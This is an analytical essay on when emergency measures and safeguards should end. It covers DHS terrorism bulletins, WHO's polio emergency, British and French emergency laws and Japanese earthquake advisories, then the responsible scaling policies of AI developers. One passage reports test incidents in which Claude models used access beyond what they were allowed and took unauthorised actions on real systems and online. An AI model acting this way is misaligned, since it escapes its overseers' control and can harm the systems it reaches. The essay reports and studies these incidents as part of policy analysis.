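For the first four and a quarter years, the end dates made almost no difference. According to DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* (2019), most bulletins lasted four to six months, and DHS usually issued the next one on the day the last one ended. In the second and third bulletins, DHS stated that its basic assessment had not changed. From November 2017 to July 2019, DHS opened five consecutive bulletins with an identical summary, which described a "generational fight" against terrorists. That description is hard to reconcile with a warning that lasts six months.

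The same list contains no alerts, so by late 2020 DHS had never used the part of the system designed for specific threats. An end date suits a threat that may pass, such as a plot against a particular event, much better than a general trend, because officials can truthfully report every six months that the trend continues.

Bulletins resumed in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reported that DHS had issued seven more by late 2022. In 2023 DHS moved its regular warnings into an annual threat assessment and reserved the advisory system for specific or imminent threats and changes in the threat level. The bulletins then stopped until the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of a "heightened threat environment"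 and set an end date of 22 September.

In 2026 the system had the opposite problem. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, and several violent attacks followed in the United States, including one on a synagogue in Michigan. The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported in mid-March that DHS had issued no new advisory since the one that expired in September and had not published the annual assessment since 2024. A funding lapse may partly explain this. According to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), a notice on the advisory website said that nobody was actively managing the site and that it was last updated on 17 February.

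Officials did not claim that the danger had passed. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) quotes a DHS spokesperson who in September called the terrorism threat "heightened and increasingly complex", and the article mentions no public advisory in force. In November the director of national intelligence told Congress that threats from Iran had substantially increased, according to Reuters' *Threats from Iran have increased substantially, US intelligence director says* (2026).

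Rolling over advisories restored a standing warning for most of the time between 2015 and 2023. That warning ended because DHS changed how it published warnings, not because anyone announced that the danger was lower. When an advisory lapses without explanation, the public can't tell whether officials think the threat has gone, have moved the warning elsewhere or have stopped updating the page. A public debriefing after each alert, as the 2009 panel suggested, would have helped.

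### Four other expiry dates

| Measure | Time limit | Extensions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's polio recommendations, 2014 | Three months | More than 40 | WHO extended them again after a meeting in May 2026 |
| Britain's "temporary" terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months, later a year | About two dozen, including replacement Acts | Permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days, then periods set by parliament | Six | It ended after almost two years, but similar powers continued |
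| Japan's earthquake advisories of 2024 and 2025 | One week | None | Both ended on time |

#### Polio

When the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international health emergency, they also issue temporary recommendations to governments. Under the International Health Regulations, these expire after three months unless WHO extends them. WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked an expert committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*.

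The regulations also prohibit temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which for polio was in May 2015. On a plain reading, the polio recommendations should have ended then. Instead, the committee has kept finding that the spread of polio is still an emergency. In March 2026, WHO (2026) reported that the committee had again reached this conclusion unanimously and recommended a three-month extension.

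The long polio emergency isn't necessarily a ratchet. Countries recorded 359 cases of wild polio in 2014 and only 6 in 2021, but the number rose to 99 in 2024. If WHO had ended the emergency at the low point, it might soon have had to declare another. WHO also aims to eradicate polio, so even a few cases are too many. It ended all seven of the other emergencies it declared between 2009 and 2024 under the same three-month rule, so committees are evidently willing to let an emergency end when an outbreak recedes. Still, "emergency" is an odd word for a programme in its thirteenth year, and the three-month limit has not led WHO to adopt a better term.

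#### The British Act

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law on 29 November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian, and Parliament limited them to six months at a time.

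Parliament replaced Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989 and renewed it roughly once a year in between. MPs could approve or reject a renewal order but not amend it, so a member who objected to one power could oppose it only by voting against the whole order. In 1983 a government-appointed reviewer, Lord Jellicoe, recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title because the words rang hollow, but the government kept them.

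Irish republicans continued to bomb British targets into the 1990s, so most of these renewals had an obvious reason. The original danger makes it harder to explain the last step, the permanent Terrorism Act that Parliament passed in 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. Ministers argued that the country also needed protection from international and other domestic terrorism.

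The renewals did help to end one power. Another reviewer, Lord Colville, recommended in 1987 that ministers give up the power to ban people from Great Britain, but the government did not let it lapse until 1998. The government could end that power alone because it decided on each power separately.

#### France

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Under French law, a state of emergency can last longer than 12 days only if parliament votes to extend it. Deputies approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. They approved the third, in May 2016, by 46 votes to 20, with far fewer of the chamber's 577 members present.

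The third extension also removed the power to search homes without a judge's approval, so France was reducing its emergency measures in stages. In early July a parliamentary inquiry reported that the state of emergency had quickly become less useful. On 14 July Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power.

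Hollande had not yet relaxed any of the measures, and the attack did not weaken the evidence that they were losing their value. But few politicians would have wanted to let emergency powers expire within days of a massacre. A vote on a fixed date can be swayed by whatever has just happened.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after six extensions. Two days earlier, a new law had put modified versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. These included house searches, which now needed a judge's approval, and restrictions on where suspects could go. The new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent, with some changes. Judging the sunset clause only by whether the state of emergency ended would therefore miss the powers that continued in modified form.

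#### Japan

Japan's government warns people when one large earthquake makes another more likely. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the island of Kyushu, it issued its first such advisory for the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone along the Pacific coast. The prime minister cancelled a foreign trip, some towns closed their beaches and some trains ran more slowly. The government ended its call for special caution a week later, on 15 August. A similar one-week advisory for the north-east in December 2025 also ended on time.

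The week has a scientific basis. In worldwide records, about 0.4% of earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 preceded a much larger one nearby within seven days. The chance of a huge Nankai earthquake in an ordinary week is about 0.1%, so the first earthquake adds around 0.3 percentage points. Aftershocks become rarer in a predictable way, at a rate roughly proportional to $1/(t+c)$, where $t$ is the number of days since the first earthquake and $c$ is a short delay. If the added risk follows the same curve and $c$ is 0.1 days, the second week has this share of the first week's added risk:

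$$\frac{\ln(14.1/7.1)}{\ln(7.1/0.1)} \approx 16\%$$

The added risk therefore falls from 0.3 points in the first week to about 0.05 in the second. Officials also chose a week because they could not expect residents to keep up special precautions for much longer.

When the 2024 advisory ended, officials told people that a huge earthquake was still possible and that they should keep up their everyday preparations. The advisory was probably easier to end because officials did not have to promise that people were safe. Terrorism agencies could copy that wording, but they have no equivalent of the aftershock curve for deciding how long an alert should last.

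### Do sunset clauses end measures?

The evidence is mostly case studies. Legislators also tend to attach sunset clauses to measures they already have doubts about, so simply comparing these measures with permanent laws would be misleading.

American states provide the largest set of cases. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that closed state agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them, and about 35 other states adopted similar laws within a few years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its law and has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged about 50 more into others. Only a small share of its commission's hundreds of reviews ended this way, though the reviews often led to changes in the agencies that survived. Closing a licensing board is also much easier than ending a counter-terrorism power.

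Studies of security laws are less encouraging. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams doubted that the clauses had produced effective review. One example is a 2003 law that let ASIO detain people for questioning. Parliament extended the law's three-year limit by ten years, then granted further extensions. In 2020 it repealed the detention power, which ASIO had never used.

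Canada gave similar powers a five-year limit in 2001, and in 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing them. The police had barely used the powers, and the minority government couldn't renew them on its own. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

A power can also lapse without anyone deciding that it is unnecessary. Section 702, an American law that allows the surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, expired on 12 June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, described the failed House vote that led to its first lapse. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to an unrelated voting bill. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that even the effect of the lapse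 was disputed. Opponents of the surveillance could welcome the lapse, but it is not evidence that the sunset clause made Congress weigh the power's value more carefully.

Sunset clauses may also make measures easier to adopt. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 and found that including a sunset provision made a bill more likely to become law. If many of those laws are later renewed, sunset clauses could increase the number of permanent measures, even though they are meant to keep measures temporary.

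On this evidence, a sunset clause is more likely to lead to a review or a partial change than to end a measure entirely. Much depends on what people must do under the clause to renew the measure.

### Writing a renewal rule that can end something

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to keep the measure, as Webster proposed, but they also need a standard of proof to meet. DHS formally had to justify each new bulletin but could do so by repeating an old paragraph. A better test is whether officials would introduce the measure today on current evidence. If the expense and disruption of changing levels justify a gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering them, officials can write that gap into the test in advance.

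Renewal should also require evidence gathered since the last decision, so renewals must be far enough apart for that evidence to arrive. In the earlier example of an agency that can observe only attacks, 15 quiet days would reduce the odds of high danger by 6%, and six quiet months would reduce them by 53%. If that agency renewed its alert every 15 days, officials would see almost the same evidence each time, and renewal would become a formality. For an agency tracking a sign that occurs ten times as often, 15 quiet days would reduce the odds by 46%. The panel's 15-day limit therefore suits an agency with a steady supply of informative signs, or an alert tied to a particular event.

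If an alert was raised because a group of attackers escaped, a recent check that they are still at large should count as new evidence for extending it, even if no new plot has been found. Otherwise the group could outlast the alert by staying quiet. A statement that the general threat remains serious should not count, because officials could write it without examining any evidence.

A cap on renewals can stop a temporary measure from continuing indefinitely, but WHO's experience with polio suggests that a cap does little if the body it binds can keep renewing the measure anyway. Someone else has to be able to enforce it. The rule should also specify what happens if the danger remains when officials reach the cap. They should then have to propose a permanent measure through the ordinary process and defend its cost. Legislators may agree to it, as they did in France and Britain, but the public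 will at least know that the measure is permanent.

The official who introduced a measure should not review it, because they may see lowering the alert level as an admission of error. A new reviewer has less to defend but could still fear blame. Automatic expiry has the advantage that nobody has to sign the order ending the measure. Independent reviewers also need some power. Jellicoe and Colville were free to criticise the British Act, but ministers could ignore them. A reviewer who can't end a measure should at least be able to make ministers answer each recommendation publicly before the next vote.

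The last choice is whether the parts of a measure expire together or separately. If they all expire on one day, officials who think even a small part is still needed have a strong reason to renew the whole measure. With separate dates, they can renew only that part. Japan's plan for the most serious Nankai warning, which follows an earthquake of about magnitude 8, ends in stages. People who could not escape a tsunami in time leave their homes for a week, then return and remain on alert for another week. WHO did something similar when it ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, replacing the temporary recommendations with longer-lasting advice on matters such as vaccination and monitoring.

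DHS set its June 2016 bulletin to expire just before the holiday season so that it could reassess the threat then. That is a sensible time to look for new threats but a hard time to withdraw a warning, because crowds are about to gather. A city that adds patrols after an attack could end half of them after 60 days and the rest after 120, moving either date by up to two weeks if it falls close to a major public event or another attack. The short delay would give officials time to assess whether a new attack had changed the threat, without committing them to another six months of patrols while people are still frightened.

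## What AI developers' policies say about relaxing safeguards

The companies that build the most capable AI models also run tiered systems. Their rules, too, specify in much more detail when a company must add safeguards than when it may remove them. Anthropic's rules are the easiest to study because it has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

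A company can relax safeguards by deciding that a model is less dangerous than it had thought, by weakening the measures that a safety level requires, by exempting some users, or by rewriting the policy. It can do one of these without doing the others.

### Safety levels and capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-2 was the default for every model. The policy also specified in advance four capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

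| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals |
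| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security and probably a similar written case |

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold corresponds to a threat level, and the ASL corresponds to a response level. Anthropic originally used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 has used it only for safeguards.

Unlike a terrorist group, which can collapse, a released model keeps its abilities. Users may get more out of it over time, which is why version 2.2 called for new tests once six months of improvements in prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. A company will therefore usually lower a model's classification because it has learned more about the model, not because the danger has passed.

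### Reclassifying a model

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was far enough below every threshold. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed one. Anthropic therefore needed a positive finding to lower the safeguards, but doubt was enough to raise them. This asymmetry looks like one of the signs of a ratchet, though Anthropic chose it openly and in advance.

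Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had been preparing these safeguards even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed them. Anthropic wrote that if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, "then we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections".

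That is a stand-down criterion, but it permits removal without requiring it, and it depends on a finding that has proved very hard to make. When Anthropic (2026) explained its next major rewrite of the policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

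A developer in this position may never be able to remove a precautionary safeguard, even if the model is harmless. Nine months after the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it was still improving its ASL-3 safeguards and mentioned no case of removing them. Removing the safeguards from an old model would also have helped little if newer models needed the same protection.

The choice of baseline also affects reclassification. Version 2.2 measured the CBRN-3 threshold by comparing what attackers could do with the model and with the online resources of 2023, so a developer could not reclassify its model as safe just because dangerous help had become easier to find elsewhere. But the ASL-3 deployment standard used a moving baseline. It required tests showing that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative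 to other available tools". That test becomes easier to pass as rival tools improve, so the same level could come to require less protection without anyone reclassifying the model.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's most recent change of classification was upward. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, so if ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by about $9^2 = 81$.

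Under version 2.2, the baseline for the equivalent threshold was the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 instead requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI. Anthropic also clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That is reasonable, but if a chip shortage, for example, masks the acceleration and then ends, the warning will come late.

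METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly already crossed it.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. If METR was right about July, the classification came almost four months late, which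 is the opposite of how a ratchet works.

Version 3.4 contains no procedure for withdrawing such a finding. The natural test would be whether the forecast acceleration happens, but the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to checking this by any date. It is also unclear how much the finding requires Anthropic to do. The policy requires an external review when a significantly redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but on a literal reading, a company can meet the threshold by forecast without having any model that crosses it.

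### Changing the safeguards within a level

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, 2.2, excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It still covered employees without such access.

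Anthropic's stated reason was that the threats behind ASL-3 did not call for this protection. The weapons scenario that worried it most was one in which large numbers of people gained access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic believed they made little difference to the risk. It also said the danger from automated research generally came from the AI systems themselves acting inside the company.

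This reasoning is based on the danger rather than the burden of the measure, as a good justification for relaxing a safeguard should be. Its weakness is that a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Having few potential thieves lowers the chance of a theft but not the harm it would cause.

The timing drew criticism, but lowering the written standard didn't necessarily remove any protection, because ASL-3 was not yet in force for any model. Anthropic strengthened its actual security later that month, when ASL-3 took effect. It listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It also promised to keep working on defences against more sophisticated insiders.

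Version 3.4 sets a firmer rule for one threshold, which covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", with classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) at least as robust as its original ones. It may replace one safeguard with another but not reduce the overall protection. Taken literally, this promise is a ratchet, because it makes no exception for evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had thought.

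Anthropic has a looser rule for the rest of its safeguards. It must either keep to the practices described in its latest risk report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The rule therefore allows temporary relaxations and small permanent ones.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may omit changes made in the 30 days before publication. A safeguard relaxed just after the cutoff could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does have a section on changes to the policy itself, including the revised threshold for automated research.

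"Equally robust" can also be hard to judge when one kind of protection replaces another. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with a promise not to retain their data. The monitoring may catch misuse as it happens, but investigators who later discover a new type of attack would have no old conversations to search. Whether this combination is stronger than keeping records depends on which attacks matter most.

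### Exempting trusted users

Developers sometimes exempt a few users from a safeguard while keeping it in force for everyone else. A biologist developing vaccines, for example, may need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic says in a summary of its safeguards that some users can access models whose output such classifiers don't restrict.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to set criteria for such exemptions and to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Those controls could include vetting users, restricting and monitoring their access, and keeping logs. In plans Anthropic published in October 2024, vetting meant checking whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial.

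Exempting individual users is the most precise way to relax a safeguard. It removes the burden where it most harms legitimate work, and the company can restore the safeguard for one user without a public announcement. But neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 sets an expiry date for exemptions, so someone has to remember to end them when a project finishes or an employee changes jobs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in the summer of 2026 in which replacement controls failed and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Testers had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is a sensible reason for an exemption. An outside company ran the test environment, which was supposed to keep the models off the internet but was misconfigured.

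In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. It was also running without cyber safeguards, and in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Exemptions that rely on vetting users don't address the second cause, because a model may act this way even when its user is trustworthy.

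These incidents involved cybersecurity safeguards, not the ASL-3 protections against weapons, so they aren't evidence that exempted biologists have caused harm. But they suggest that a company should test replacement controls before removing the original safeguard.

### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic's policy places few limits on how the company may rewrite it and does not require anyone to show that the danger has fallen. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish a change before it took effect, while version 3.4 also allows it to publish on the day the change takes effect.

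Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed for relaxing safeguards, in a footnote to the section on policy changes. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

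Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole structure of the earlier policy. Anthropic had never defined most of the safeguards for ASL-4 and above. The new version instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold, such as a strong case that the model won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. It keeps the ASL labels only for safeguards that already exist.

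Version 3.0 also separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the most demanding measures are now recommendations, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic said it gave up the old structure because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of those levels.

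An honest rewrite of a policy may be better than a level that keeps its name but loses its content. British officials did roughly the latter when they kept the names of the threat levels and changed the definitions. However, an argument is harder to check than a list of required controls. Outsiders can see when a company drops a control from a list, but they may be unable to point to what is missing from a weaker argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it has outsiders review some of its reports to address this.

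The current policy also ties some restraint to competition. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty also ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. A company can meet this stand-down criterion while the danger is rising, because the arrival of a second dangerous model would satisfy it.

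### What rivals' behaviour allows

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The table compares OpenAI's conditions for making such adjustments with Anthropic's.

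| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on its own small contribution |
| What the company must establish | That the rival's actions pose a serious risk to the world | That the risks have actually changed, after rigorous checks | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals' |
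| What it must make public | The overall level of risk, including from its own models | That it is making an adjustment | Its analysis of rivals, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public |
| Limit on how far safeguards can fall | None stated | They must stay more protective than the rival's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | None specific to this rule |

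As written, OpenAI's version is the strictest. It applies only after a release, which outsiders can verify, while Anthropic's footnote could apply on the basis of a prediction. It also sets a minimum standard, though a low one, since a company could meet it by being slightly more careful than a very careless rival. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy adds a requirement that both the board and the trust approve the risk report if the argument from marginal risk (the risk that one developer adds to what others already impose) plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

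Some safety advocates criticized OpenAI's clause. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, in its account. Whether marginal risk justifies relaxing safeguards at all is a separate question from how well a company has written its clause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" much as Anthropic uses its thresholds. In the framework's 2025 versions, the company treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole field, because they would do much less good if other developers didn't adopt them. All three companies have left themselves room to do less than they recommend if their rivals do less.

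In 2026, however, OpenAI was adding safeguards. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many strongly defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

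Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments for safety used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

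California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. They also agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, which somewhat limits how far they can relax safeguards, although they judge for themselves what is acceptable.

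Both sets of rules require a developer to explain any weakening of its framework, but the developer doesn't need evidence that the danger has fallen or approval from a regulator. This requirement could still discourage careless changes, especially if the company expects to defend its explanation after an accident.

Companies also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a voluntary promise was never in the document that regulators look at, a company may therefore be able to weaken the promise without changing that document.

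### The models that left the market for 19 days

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, a restriction that no company policy had called for. The models were available again on 1 July.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, discussed this alongside an executive order from the same month. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The title reflects the view that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

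The restriction ended after 19 days, so it did not get stuck. It was also extremely costly to Anthropic, whose business depends on its best models, so it fits the pattern of expensive measures ending sooner. But the quick end doesn't show that there was a good stand-down rule. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models returned because Anthropic had fixed a problem, because officials had found less danger than they feared, or because the two sides had reached a deal. Other developers can learn little from the case about how to get their own models back on the market.

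### Stronger safeguards and weaker promises

Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards since 2023 but weakened some of its written commitments. The table shows the main changes to its policy and omits versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly revised definitions.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between major tests instead of three; an early ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3 | New threshold for AI research; new reports on abilities and safeguards |
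| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excluded more insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Arguments replaced required safeguards for future levels; many measures became recommendations | Regular risk reports, with external review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust could request external reviews and had to approve the reviewers |
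| 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research threshold harder to meet; fewer staff guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

Most of the loosening concerns what Anthropic must do, while much of the tightening concerns disclosure. The change to the testing interval shows why critics are suspicious. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, then doubled the three-month deadline. It said the shorter deadline had led staff to test often instead of improving the tests. That may well be true, but outsiders will be hard to convince because Anthropic changed the deadline after missing it.

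*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a broader version of this criticism around the release of Opus 4. One commenter accepted that Anthropic had changed an early commitment but asked whether this was technically a breach, because the company had not determined that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Precautionary safeguards can therefore protect the public while sparing a company the duties that begin only when it declares a threshold crossed.

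Anthropic has one written rule against backing down for convenience, which applies to the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These goals are not binding commitments, but the company says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes only one example of a goal on testing its own safeguards, and it is encouraging. The company removed that goal in October 2026 because it had finished the work almost three months early.

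Anthropic has sometimes done more than it promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive described its recent steps as voluntary and unilateral and hoped to formalise them over time. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

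None of this shows that safeguards have ratcheted up. Models became much more capable over the same period, and nobody has yet identified an ASL-3 safeguard that should have ended because the danger fell. The weaker promises also have a plausible explanation. Anthropic made its strictest commitments when the abilities they covered were years away, and keeping them would have required no sacrifice until those abilities arrived. Once they were close, the company knew more about what the safeguards would involve, but it also had more to lose by keeping its word. Its published reasons aren't enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

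## Writing conditions for relaxing an AI safety level

In August 2026 Anthropic relaxed a safeguard on its model Claude Fable 5. The model had launched with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter, which reduced these handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests. People can now ask Fable 5 what their lab results mean, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

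The change was probably sensible, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what evidence would justify narrowing a filter. Such policies consist largely of if-then commitments, as Karnofsky calls them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). These require certain protections once a model has a dangerous ability but leave open when the protections may end.

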